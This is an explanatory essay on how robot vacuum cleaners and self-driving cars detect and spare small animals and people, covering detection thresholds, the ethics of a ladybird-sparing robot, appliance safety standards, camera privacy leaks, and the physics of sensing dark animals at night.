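The share is so low because ladybirds are much rarer than crumbs and bits of fluff, so 2% of the crumbs and fluff outnumber 95% of the ladybirds by 21 to 1. If only 1 object in 10,000 were a ladybird, the share would fall below 0.5%. It would be higher in autumn, when some ladybirds come indoors for the winter.

Another check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose every flagged object goes through a second detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors make mistakes independently. The false alarms fall from 1,998 to about 40, and 69% of the stops are now for a ladybird. The number of dead ladybirds rises from 5 to about 10, because the second detector misses some that the first one caught. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since detectors tend to be fooled by the same things. The pizza, for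 example, passes both the colour check and the spot check because it looks like a ladybird.

Most detectors produce a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the designer picks a threshold above which the robot stops. Lowering the threshold saves more ladybirds but causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off with invented numbers for a single detector that examines 100,000 objects, 100 of them ladybirds. The second row is the example above.

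| Threshold | Ladybirds recognised | Other things flagged | Ladybirds killed | Needless stops | Share of stops for a ladybird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Low | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Raising the threshold from very low to low avoids 7,992 needless stops and kills 4 more ladybirds, or one for every 1,998 stops avoided. Raising it from low to high kills one more for every 120 stops avoided, and raising it from high to very high kills one more for about every 6. A designer who picks a threshold therefore implicitly decides how many needless stops a ladybird's life is worth. A better detector would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose one.

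Picking the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes overall treats a dead ladybird and a needless stop as equally bad. In the table, the very high threshold makes the fewest mistakes, 60, but at that setting the robot kills half the ladybirds. With a detector that never flagged anything, it would classify 99.9% of the objects correctly and kill every ladybird.

Designers can make the choice explicit by weighing the harm of killing a ladybird against the drawbacks of stopping, as before. The robot should stop when *q* × *H* > *C*, where *q* is the probability that the object is a ladybird, *H* is the badness of killing one and *C* is the badness of a stop. A designer who makes the robot stop at a *q* of 4.5% is treating a ladybird's death as at least 22 times as bad as a stop. The intuitive rule that the robot should stop only if the object is more likely than not to be a live beetle implies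 that the death is only twice as bad as a stop. Few people who care about ladybirds at all would accept that if the stop lasts a few seconds. Doubt about whether ladybirds can suffer lowers *H*, but it would have to be very strong to justify a threshold of 50%.

Bendel mentions Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, as a possible alternative to decision trees. A simpler remedy is to keep the tree and write the threshold beside the question "Is it an animal?", along with how many needless stops the designer was willing to accept for each ladybird saved. The threshold probably affects how many ladybirds die more than any other moral assumption in the machine, and it is easy to overlook in a settings file.

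### What the robot could do instead of stopping

The right threshold also depends on what the robot does when it finds something, because that determines *C*. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects each time it cleans. With the low threshold it would make about 21 stops, 20 of them needless. If each stop lasts ten seconds, cleaning takes three and a half minutes longer, which most owners would hardly notice. But if the robot waits at each stop for someone to come and look, the floor will not get cleaned while the owner is at work.

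Stopping is the simplest action to program, but the designer must decide when the robot starts again. In Bendel's handbook chapter the robot pauses for a while, and in the press release it waits for the insect to leave. A ladybird settled in for the winter may stay for months, and a dead one will not leave at all, so the robot needs a time limit and a safe action to take when it runs out.

Steering round the insect solves most of this. Misselhorn (2018) mentions it as one of the robot's options in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, a German introduction to machine ethics. Robot vacuum cleaners already steer round chair legs, so the main drawback of a false alarm is a crumb left on the floor, and the designer can set a very low detection threshold. The robot would have to keep its side brushes, which reach beyond the body on many models, clear of the insect. It would also have to recognise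 the ladybird again on its next pass, when the insect may have walked a metre.

Bendel wrote that the robot could try to scare animals away and that this works with some species. It is poorly suited to ladybirds, which often pull in their legs and play dead when disturbed, and so stay in the brush's path. A spider is more likely to run, but it may run under the sofa, where the robot will clean later.

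The robot could also alert the owner, who might carry the insect outside, where it would be better off than on a kitchen floor. But false alarms would then be a bigger problem. With the low threshold, the owner would receive about 22 messages for every real ladybird and would probably soon ignore them all. A photograph in each message would help, because a person can tell a ladybird from a crumb at a glance. The two actions should also have separate thresholds, so that the robot steers round anything that might be a ladybird but sends a message only when the detection is nearly certain.

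Collecting the insect alive is the most elaborate option. Bendel imagined a separate container from which the owner could release the ladybirds outdoors. The robot would not have to stop, and it would do no harm if it mistook a piece of pizza for a ladybird and put it in the container. But he acknowledged that the insects might be injured on the way in. If the owner forgot to empty the container, they would also die more slowly than in the dust bin.

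Another approach is to have the machine recognise litter instead of insects. Angsa, a German company, has been developing a robot that picks up litter from lawns piece by piece. Bendel reports, based on the company's own account, that the prototype could tell cigarette butts and French fries from leaves, dirt and insects, and removed only the litter. Such a machine leaves an insect alone even if its training didn't include that species. A robot vacuum cleaner can't examine every grain of dust, but it could check anything larger than a few millimetres and pick it up only if it clearly recognises a crumb or a piece of fluff. It would miss some crumbs as a result, but it would also suck up fewer beetles.

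### Whether LADYBIRD is a moral machine

Bendel calls LADYBIRD a "simple moral machine", meaning one that acts morally well by following a few simple rules in the standard situations it was developed for, or by analysing stored cases to make correct decisions. A complex moral machine, such as a self-driving car in an accident with people, has to master many morally difficult situations.

The planned robot fits this definition if its detector works. The prototype fits it less well, because it responded to an artificial ladybird and would presumably not have stopped for a brown beetle. The definition is also very broad. It covers a lift door that reopens when it touches someone, since the door follows one simple rule in a standard situation and avoids hurting people, yet hardly anyone would call the door moral. Bendel says he offers the term as a guide and sees no need for a sharp boundary.

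In Moor's classification, LADYBIRD is an implicit ethical agent rather than an explicit one. The principle behind it, that it is wrong to harm animals without good reason, is in the annotations, which the robot cannot access. When Bendel writes that a robot "decides", he means that it selects one of the options people have given it, and that it does so neither freely nor consciously.

Misselhorn opens her book with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and then a spider, to answer the suspicion that machine ethics is just science fiction. The robot is autonomous in a minimal sense, because nobody steers it. She argues that its decision is moral because it concerns whether one may kill animals to clean. Ordinary models can't yet make such a decision, she adds, but there have been attempts to give a Roomba an ethics module, with an optional "kill button" for spiders. If she means LADYBIRD,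 this overstates what was done, because the students built their robot from prefabricated modules, not a Roomba, and Bendel's chapter presents the button as something a designer could add.

Her argument shows that the choice has moral content, but not that the robot makes it. She considers the objection that the programmer decides, not the machine, and replies that progress in AI is blurring the line. Chess programs play far better than the people who wrote them, and the developers of the Go program AlphaGo couldn't say in advance which moves it would choose. That is a fair point about AlphaGo, but LADYBIRD's decision tree has only three main questions, and a programmer can list every path through it in a minute. Only the detector is hard to predict, if it has learned from examples, and this makes it uncertain which objects the robot will identify as ladybirds without affecting whether ladybirds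 matter.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) challenge the whole idea most directly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They point out that many machines can hurt people, including blenders, lawn mowers and automatic doors, and that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the machine. If the purpose of a "moral" robot is to prevent harm, they argue, it needs to be safe, and its makers should call it a safe robot. A dog that visits patients in a care home needs training to behave reliably around them, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They worry that the word "moral" will make people believe a robot cares about them, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

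Their argument is about harm to people, but it applies to ladybirds with little change. Like a lift door, LADYBIRD has a sensor that stops the machine before it injures something. The prototype's alarm illustrates the worry about misleading the public, because a robot that cries out in a woman's voice when it finds a ladybird seems upset when it isn't.

Other philosophers have disputed both the argument and the moratorium. One reply is that safety is one value among several and can conflict with the others. A care robot that minimised every risk to an old man's health would never bring him a glass of wine, so it has to weigh his health against his freedom. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the wine example themselves, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. The conflict in LADYBIRD's case, between an insect's life and a clean floor, is much milder, and the designer can settle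 it in advance by choosing a threshold. The reply may justify moral reasoning in some care robots, but it doesn't show that a vacuum cleaner needs it.

A better reply in LADYBIRD's case is that safety engineers usually start with a settled view of whom they are protecting. The designer of a lift door can assume that passengers matter, but somebody has to argue that ladybirds do, and decide whether spiders do and how many needless stops an insect's life is worth. Calling the result a safety feature can hide those judgements, as can calling it "animal-friendly" if the owner has set the robot to suck up spiders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept all this and answer that people should make the judgements, either before the robot leaves the factory or when the owner sets it up.

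That answer seems right for a machine this simple. The annotated tree is still useful because it records what those people decided and why, but it doesn't make the vacuum cleaner a moral reasoner. Dropping the word "moral" would sacrifice little of practical value. The proposed moratorium covers only robots that supposedly reason about ethics, so a manufacturer could sell the same machine as an insect-safe vacuum cleaner, though the box would have to specify which insects that includes.

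## How robot vacuum cleaners on sale avoid people and pets

Robot vacuum cleaners on sale use several layers of equipment to protect people and pets. All of these layers except the camera and its recognition software work without identifying the obstacle, so they protect a tortoise or a crawling baby even if no programmer thought of either. No manufacturer appears to sell a model designed to spare insects.

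### Protection without recognition

The simplest protection is that the machine is light and slow. If a 5 kg robot hits something at 0.3 metres per second and its bumper gives way by 1 cm, the average force is its kinetic energy divided by that distance:

*F* = *E*/*d* = 0.23 J / 0.01 m = 23 newtons

This force is about the weight of a 2.3 kg object and lasts less than a tenth of a second. A cat would feel a nudge but should not be hurt.

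The bumper is a sprung shell around the front of the robot. When it touches something, it presses a switch, and the software stops the wheels, backs the robot away and turns it. Drop sensors underneath the robot shine infrared light at the floor and detect its reflection. If there is no reflection, the robot stops so that it doesn't fall down the stairs and hit someone.

Two cut-outs can limit injuries from the brush. A jammed brush motor draws more current, so the software can switch it off when the current passes a limit. Many robots also have sprung wheels that drop when someone picks the machine up. The software detects this and stops the motors before fingers reach the brush.

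Better-equipped models also measure distances. A lidar in a small turret on top of the robot sweeps a laser beam around the room, mainly to draw a map. The beam is usually about 10 cm above the floor, so it detects a sitting cat but passes over a sock.

For lower objects, some robots use structured light. A projector throws a known pattern, such as a line, onto the scene, and a camera a few centimetres away records where the pattern falls. The nearer the surface, the further the pattern shifts in the picture. If *b* is the gap between projector and camera, *f* the focal length of the camera in pixels and *s* the shift in pixels, the distance is

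*z* = *bf*/*s*

With a gap of 3 cm and a focal length of 500 pixels, a surface 20 cm away shifts the line by 75 pixels, and one 19.5 cm away shifts it by about 77. A bump the size of a ladybird therefore moves the line by roughly two pixels. The robot might detect that, but a crumb or a ripple in the carpet would look much the same.

The table compares how these layers would work for a cat, the loose hair of someone lying on the floor, and a ladybird.

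| Layer | What sets it off | Cat | Loose hair | Ladybird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight and speed | Always present | Softens a bump | No help | No help |
| Bumper | Contact with something solid | Stops the robot | No help, hair slides underneath | No help |
| Drop sensors | Missing floor | Help only at stairs | No help | No help |
| Brush cut-outs | A jammed brush or a lifted robot | Limit injury to a tail or paw | May act late | No help |
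| Lidar | A surface at the height of the beam | Detects it | Detects the head but not the hair | No help |
| Structured light | A raised shape near the floor | Detects it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Camera recognition | An object the software has learned to avoid | Depends on its training | Depends on recognising the person | Depends on its training |

### What the cameras recognise

Camera recognition lets a robot avoid some things on the floor and pick up others. Dreame's *Best Robot Vacuums With Obstacle Avoidance (2026)* advertises a model with two cameras that steers around more than 240 objects, some as small as 1 mm. The robot also uses structured light to detect thin objects that cameras can miss, such as cables and pens. These claims come from Dreame, which sells the robot for about 2,300 Canadian dollars.

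Sensors that good may well detect a ladybird, which is several millimetres tall, but the robot will still try to suck it up if its software treats it as dirt.

Some models do recognise larger living things. Roborock's Saros 20 pauses its main brush near pets, so its software must be able to detect them. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, says Ecovacs's privacy policy describes blurring any area of an image where the device detects the shape of a human body. A robot could use the same detection to keep its brush away from someone asleep on the floor.

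However, much of the advertising is about protecting the carpet and the robot. A cord can jam the brush, and Dreame promises pet owners that its robot will drive around an "accident" instead of smearing it across the room. "Pet-friendly" can therefore mean that a robot handles pet messes well, which is little evidence that it is safe for pets.

Independent tests have a similar emphasis. In *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, the review site RTINGS describes a course with shoes, socks, two kinds of cord, a pet bowl and imitation pet waste in two spots, always arranged the same way. According to *Test Bench 1.0*, which introduced the test, the score depends on how often the robot touches an obstacle, avoids it completely or gets caught so badly that a tester has to step in. Testers run the course three times because obstacle avoidance can be inconsistent.

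Another reviewer, Vacuum Wars, ran five tests in mid-2025, using pet waste, toys, cloth, cords and a mixture of them all. The "pet test" used simulated waste and no pet. Most robots failed at least one test, but Roborock's Saros 10R had a perfect score. *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* describes Vacuum Wars' 2026 ranking, which uses a standard course of 24 common household obstacles and a harder "torture test". The reviewer scores the whole robot's performance and gives no points for having particular sensors.

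This scoring is sensible because a buyer cares whether the robot avoids the sock, not how. But a perfect result on a short course is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a robot fails with a fraction *r* of objects, and its failures are independent, it has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of avoiding *n* objects in a row. A robot that fails with one object in ten would still avoid all 24 objects about 8% of the time. It would avoid a single object in three runs out of three 73% of the time.

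A high score for avoiding shoes and cords is also weak evidence that a robot will avoid a sleeping child or a kitten. Testers could learn more by adding a wig, a stuffed cat with a long tail and a plastic beetle to the course. All three are cheap, and the wig would let testers reproduce the best-known accident with a robot vacuum cleaner.

### The woman in Changwon

On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman was asleep on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea, when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. The pain woke her, but she couldn't free herself, so she called the fire department. Two paramedics removed her hair from the nozzle, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). WTOP (2015), citing Korean press coverage, reported that she lost about 10 strands and had no serious injury. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner*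 included the Changwon fire service's photograph of the rescue.

The incident is well documented, but some coverage was careless. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first identified the machine as a Roomba, then added an update in which iRobot said it was not one of its models. Crowe also reported that the robot kept running for more than a minute after it caught the hair.

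Dawn wrote that the robot had apparently mistaken the hair for dust. A basic model, however, sucks up whatever passes under it without identifying it. Hair on a floor should usually be cleaned up, but this hair was attached to a person, and a robot without recognition had no way to detect that.

It is unclear which sensors this robot had, but the usual ones would have done little to prevent the accident. If her hair was spread out in front of her head, the brush could reach it before the bumper touched anything solid. A lidar beam might have hit her head but passed over her hair. The drop sensors would not have reacted, because there was no drop. A brush cut-out would have triggered only once the hair was tight enough to slow the motor, when she was already caught.

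The accident showed that people in a room aren't always standing or on the furniture. TimesLIVE pointed out that sitting and sleeping on the floor are common in South Korea. People elsewhere also lie on the floor to exercise or play with children, and an elderly person who has fallen may lie there for hours. A robot that starts on a timer could reach someone who can't push it away.

A second assumption, carried over from ordinary vacuum cleaners, is that someone is holding the handle and would notice a sleeping person or switch the machine off at the first cry. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a brush, but no one is holding the machine while it runs.

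Pets with long fur or thin tails face a similar danger, and they can't call for help. Owners are unlikely to report that a cat lost a few hairs, so published incidents are a poor guide to how often robots hurt pets.

### What the safety standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main safety standard for household vacuum cleaners, IEC 60335-2-2. An amendment, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), added robots to the standard and defined them as automatic cleaners that work without human control within a limited area. The current eighth edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), replaced the 2019 edition in July 2026.

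India's national version gives the detailed requirements. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2021) is based on the 2009 international edition, so the current wording may differ, but the IEC's summaries of its main changes in 2019 and 2026 don't mention dropping any of these rules:

- Accessible hazardous moving parts must stop within one second when they lose contact with the floor.
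- At the edge of a stair, the robot must stop or back away.
- The robot must have an off switch.
- It must withstand a 60 kg load for a minute without a short circuit or damage that makes it unsafe.
- On a glass slope of 10 degrees, it may go at most 10% faster than it did on the level carpet used for the standard's heating test.

If electronics control the stair protection or the one-second stop, testers must repeat those tests with faults introduced into the circuit. The software must also have measures to deal with specified faults. The standard is less strict about object recognition, for which these rules set no test.

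The one-second rule would not have helped the woman in Changwon, because her robot never left the floor. A brush could also wind in a lot of hair in one second. The surface of a roller 4 cm across, turning 1,000 times a minute, travels about 2 metres in that time, which is longer than almost anyone's hair. The rule makes more sense as protection for someone who picks up a running robot.

The general standard for household appliances requires protection from moving parts, but the vacuum cleaner standard exempts rotating brushes. The exemption is a note in the Indian text and became part of the main text in IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2019). Some exemption is unavoidable, since a fully enclosed brush couldn't sweep. But the standard could still require makers to show that a robot's brush stops quickly when it catches hair, and a test with a wig would be easy to write.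 The 2026 edition adds an overload test for the motors that drive the brush and wheels. Such tests mainly check for overheating, so this one may not help much when the brush catches hair.

The standard covers common hazards to people in and around the home, but it generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance or people who can't use it safely without supervision. That may be reasonable for a machine that an adult operates, but it is less suitable for one that can drive up to a baby on a rug. The Indian version requires robots to come with cautionary instructions about preparing the room and "constant care", which leaves much of the problem to the owner.

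The standard covers vacuum cleaners for cleaning animals' coats, but its rules for robots contain no separate requirement to avoid injuring pets. Some of the protection meant for people also benefits pets.

The first edition of ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots, went a little further. According to the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2014), it dealt mainly with hazards to people but included domestic animals and property "where appropriate", the same qualification that EU machinery law uses. It classed both animals and property as "safety-related objects".

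The second edition seems likely to do less to protect pets. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft for public comment, limits its scope "primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions domestic animals in its scope statement. It also excludes cleaning robots that IEC 60335-2-2 covers. A final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025, and the 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the replacement.

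The draft service-robot standard excludes cleaning robots, which avoids giving makers two sets of rules for one machine. But the household standard lacks protection for pets, and the exclusion means makers can't look to the new standard for it. The simplest remedy would be to add a pet test to the household standard, perhaps with a dummy tail.

### The privacy cost of recognition

A robot that uses a camera to tell a pet from a sock has to film the home. Engineers also need pictures from real homes to train the software, and the most useful ones can be very private.

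In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken training pictures inside homes, and that iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, a company that pays workers around the world to label data (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2022). In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted some of the pictures in online forums. One series showed a young woman on the toilet. Another picture showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on his stomach across a hallway floor, his face clearly visible.

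The picture of the boy is also the kind of picture a robot needs to learn from, because a model trained only on people who are standing up may fail to recognise someone lying down, as the woman in Changwon was. Such pictures could prevent an accident, but they are also among those that many families would least want a stranger to see.

The images came from product testing, not from ordinary customers, the reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace. The case is therefore limited evidence about robots sold in shops, but the testers may not have understood what they agreed to. Nearly a dozen later came forward because they felt misled about how iRobot would protect their data, according to MIT Technology Review (2023).

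Customers' own pictures can also leave the home. CHOICE reports that employees of Ecovacs's affiliates in China may look at an image if the owner gives permission and the company's AI can't recognise an object. In *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, Schneier (2024) summarised an Australian news report that Ecovacs's privacy policy allowed it to collect photos, videos, voice recordings and maps of homes for research. The company could keep recordings even after the owner deleted them through the app.

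Intruders can also see through a robot's camera if it is connected to the internet. In May 2024, hackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 robots within a week, in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. They shouted obscenities through the speakers and drove the robots around. Android Authority adds that the hackers could see through the camera and chase pets, and that security researchers had already told Ecovacs about serious flaws.

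ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that the broadcaster had itself hacked the same model to prove the flaw existed. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* reports that the ABC reporter worked with a security researcher and had the owner's permission.

The hijackings were a safety problem as well as a privacy problem. Software that recognises a dog doesn't protect it if an intruder is steering the robot and using the camera to find the dog. Low weight still helps, and so does a bumper that stops the wheels, provided remote commands can't override it. Makers should therefore keep the speed limit, bumper response and brush cut-out in a part of the system that can't be changed over the internet. The 2026 edition of the household standard clarifies its rules on remote operation. The service-robot draft also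 covers cyber security and data privacy, but it doesn't apply to cleaning robots.

A robot can recognize what is in front of it without sending pictures anywhere. Its software can examine each image on board, pass "person ahead" to the planner and delete the image. Training is harder to keep private, but makers can pay informed volunteers, stage scenes with actors and dolls, or generate artificial pictures. These methods cost more or may represent real homes less well, but that seems acceptable to avoid another leak.

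Makers could also prevent some accidents without teaching robots to recognise people. A robot with lidar already has a map of the home, so it can detect a low obstacle that wasn't there yesterday. Switching off the brush within a metre of any such obstacle would protect the hair of most people asleep on the floor. The robot would also leave dirt around every shoe or bag newly left on the floor, but the owner could clean that up later.

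This method can't protect a ladybird, which is too low for the lidar to detect and hard to tell from a crumb by shape alone. The robot would need a camera to recognise one, but the camera could point down at the few centimetres of floor just ahead of the brush. It would then film very little that the residents would want to keep private.

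## How self-driving cars sense small and dark animals

On 3 October 2026, Tesla's head, Elon Musk, announced that its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main obstacle to longer hours was the danger to pets that the cars struggle to see after sunset, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, called this difficulty the textbook weakness of cameras, which need light and contrast. Tesla's robotaxis depend on cameras, while Waymo's also have lidar and radar.

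Tesla's robotaxi service closed at midnight when it launched in June 2025. In September 2025, when the cars still had safety monitors, Tesla extended the hours to 2 a.m., according to Teslarati. In August 2026 Tesla cut them to 10 p.m. without a formal explanation. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, connects the cut with the move away from supervised rides. If that is right, Tesla was willing to drive around small animals late at night as long as an employee was also watching the road.

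Tesla has extended the hours of its Austin service again since Musk's post. On 12 October, Price (2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*) reported that Musk was promoting a software update designed to detect animals in difficult night-time conditions. By 17 October the service ran until midnight (Rockweew, 2026, *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*), and within another week it ran until 1 a.m., with the last rides limited to nearby destinations (Rockweew, 2026, *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*).

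Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on 21 October that the Robotaxi service would run until 2 a.m. "very soon" and around the clock by the end of 2026. In September he had expected round-the-clock service in about a month, once Tesla had integrated the next stage of an upgrade called v15, according to 信報財經新聞's *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營*. The longer hours suggest that Tesla is confident in its software, but they don't measure how many animals the cars still miss.

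### How much of a cat each sensor receives

Suppose a cat is standing side-on in the road 30 metres ahead. It is 25 cm tall and 45 cm long without its tail. A kitten is 12 cm tall and 20 cm long, and an adult pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide. If a sensor takes *r* samples per degree in each direction, the number that fall within a rectangle around the animal is about

*n* = (57.3)² × *r*² × *wh*/*d*²

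where *w* and *h* are its width and height, *d* is the distance, and 57.3 converts radians to degrees. The table uses resolutions that are plausible for current equipment but don't describe any particular car.

| Sensor | Assumed resolution | Kitten | Cat | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 pixels per degree | 80 pixels | 370 pixels | 2,800 pixels |
| Thermal camera | 20 pixels per degree | 35 pixels | 160 pixels | 1,240 pixels |
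| Lidar | A pulse every 0.2 degrees | 2 returns | 10 returns | 78 returns |
| Radar | 1 degree | Part of one cell | Part of one cell | About 3 cells |

The adult covers seven to eight times as much of the view as the cat, and about 35 times as much as the kitten. The animals fill only part of their rectangles, so the real numbers of returns are lower, but halving the distance quadruples them. At 15 metres, just beyond the stopping distance of a car at 25 mph, the lidar gets about 40 returns from the cat and 9 from the kitten.

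An animal reflects light from street lamps and headlights into the camera, and it is easier to detect the more its brightness differs from that of the road behind it. Headlights help because a cat's upright side reflects their light back towards the car, while the flat road scatters much of it forwards. The cat's eyes also shine brightly if it looks at the car. The hardest animal for a camera to detect is a grey one facing away from the car, at the edge of the headlight beam or beyond it.

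Lidar emits its own light. A pulse takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach the cat and return. If the lidar is 2 metres above the ground, a pulse that hits the cat halfway up its body would otherwise have hit the road 2 metres farther on. The lidar can therefore distinguish the cat from the road by distance, even if the cat is exactly the colour of the tarmac. For the kitten the gap is about 90 cm, still far more than a good lidar's error of a few centimetres.

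Dark fur reflects less laser light, but at 30 metres a lidar still receives more than enough to detect it. If a lidar can detect a surface that reflects 10% of the light from 200 metres away, the same surface returns about 44 times as much light from 30 metres. The bigger problem is that a small animal produces few returns. Two points just above the road could be a kitten, a leaf or a splash of water, and software that discards isolated points as noise may discard the kitten. Combining several sweeps or using a higher-resolution lidar helps, but fog and heavy rain make the problem worse.

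Radar also works in the dark, using radio waves about 4 millimetres long. At 30 metres, a 1-degree radar cell is half a metre wide, so the cat's echo merges with those of anything beside it, and a drinks can or a manhole cover may reflect more strongly than the cat. Radar is good at measuring speed towards or away from the car, but this doesn't help much when a cat is sitting still or crossing at right angles, because it then approaches the car at almost the same speed as the road does. Lambert credits both lidar and radar with handling grey kittens, but this seems to overstate what ordinary radar can do.

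A thermal camera needs no lamp because it detects the infrared radiation that warm things give off. It can register temperature differences of about 0.05 °C, so fur 5 °C warmer than the road differs by 100 times that minimum. Fur insulates well, so its surface stays close to air temperature and contrasts less with the road than the animal's body temperature suggests. In Texas, tarmac that has been in the sun all day may still be warmer than a cat's coat in the evening. As the road cools, it may match the coat's temperature for a while, leaving almost as little contrast in the thermal image as in an ordinary camera's.

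### Counting photons

Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes Musk's argument that ordinary cameras work very well in the dark if the AI does "the photon count". The idea is that software can use the raw numbers from the sensor, which contain faint differences that a picture processed for human eyes may lose.

There is good physics behind this, and it also shows where the method stops working. Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies by chance. If a patch of road sends *N* photons to each pixel on average, the typical variation is √*N*. Suppose the animal covers *n* pixels and differs in brightness from the road by a fraction *c*. Its total then differs from that of an equal patch of road by *cnN* photons, while the chance variation is about √(*nN*). The ratio of signal to noise is

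*S* = *c*√(*nN*)

A common rule of thumb is that reliable detection needs a ratio of about 5. The next table gives the number of photons per pixel needed to reach that ratio at 30 metres, if the cat and the kitten each fill half their rectangles (185 and 40 pixels respectively).

| Difference in brightness | Cat | Kitten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 16 |
| 5% | 54 | 250 |
| 1% | 1,350 | 6,250 |

Under weak street lighting of 5 lux, a pixel 3 micrometres wide behind a good lens would collect roughly 60 photons from tarmac in a thirtieth of a second. That is about enough to detect a cat whose brightness differs from the road's by 5%, but too few to detect a kitten with the same contrast. This calculation leaves out the sensor's electronic noise. Musk is therefore right that a camera can detect animals in scenes that seem very dark to a person. But if the contrast falls to a fifth, the camera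 needs 25 times as many photons, and it can't detect an animal with zero contrast however many photons it collects.

The camera can gather more light with a longer exposure or by adding frames together. This works for a kitten that sits still. A cat running across the road at 8 metres per second moves 27 cm in a thirtieth of a second, more than half its length, so a longer exposure would blur it into a faint streak. Software can try to track the movement and line up the frames, but it first needs a rough estimate of the animal's position.

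Tesla's manual for the Cybercab lists unlit and poorly lit roads among the conditions that can keep the cameras from providing accurate information, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026). The Chinese technology site also describes a September 2025 crash that Tesla reported to the US road safety regulator, in which a Model Y in the Austin service hit a dog that had run into the road. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. Potter adds that the regulator is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility involving the company's driver-assistance software.

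### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and it has never sold a car with lidar. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) traces Musk's case against lidar. He called it a fool's errand in 2019 and a "local maximum" in 2022, meaning that it brings quick progress but leads away from the best solution. In August 2025 he argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to use when their readings conflict.

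Suppose a car's camera misses 30% of dark cats and its lidar independently misses 10%. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a cat, it misses only 3% of them, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both detect a cat, it has fewer false alarms but misses 37% of the cats, compared with 10% using the lidar alone. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car less safe if engineers combine the sensors' outputs badly.

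Removing the lidar ends the disagreement, but it leaves the car with the 30% miss rate in every case. A better solution is to weigh each sensor's report by how reliable that sensor is under the current conditions, which means giving the lidar more weight at night than at noon. Tesla's own cars have to do something similar whenever two cameras view the same area and one has the sun or a headlight shining into its lens.

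Dmitri Dolgov, the co-chief executive of Waymo, argues instead that camera-only systems get safer at first with more miles and training, but level off too early. The photon calculation supports him for animals with almost no contrast, since training can't recover information that never reached the sensor. But the calculation doesn't show where the levelling-off begins, and a camera-only car might still become safer than most human drivers, who also rely on their eyes.

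Cost used to be a stronger argument for cameras over lidar. Lidar now costs the car maker Rivian a few hundred dollars per vehicle, according to Potter. A bill in New Jersey would require two kinds of sensing in addition to cameras. Popa notes that Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars already run around the clock.

In 2022, Zhijian Liu and colleagues published a comparison that gives some idea of how much worse each design performs in the dark. They tested BEVFusion, their method for combining camera and lidar data, on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds objects in the right place with few false alarms.

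| Method | Day | Night | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (BEVDet) | 33.7 | 13.5 | 60% |
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 62.8 | 35.4 | 44% |
| Camera and lidar (BEVFusion) | 68.5 | 42.8 | 38% |

The combined method did best by day and by night, and the camera-only method lost the largest share of its score in the dark. Lidar does not need daylight, but its score also fell a lot at night, probably because the night scenes contained a harder mix of objects. Camera-only methods have improved greatly since 2022, and the test did not include Tesla's system. The benchmark scores the detection of cars, pedestrians and traffic cones but not animals, so it can only suggest how well these methods would detect a cat.

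Lidar is no guarantee either. The Waymo that killed KitKat had it, but the cat was in the blind space beneath the car.

### Thermal cameras and small animals

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits thermal cameras alongside ordinary cameras, lidar and radar. Several makers of expensive cars have also offered thermal night vision that warns the driver of people and large animals. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, and they can't work behind the windscreen because glass blocks the radiation they detect.

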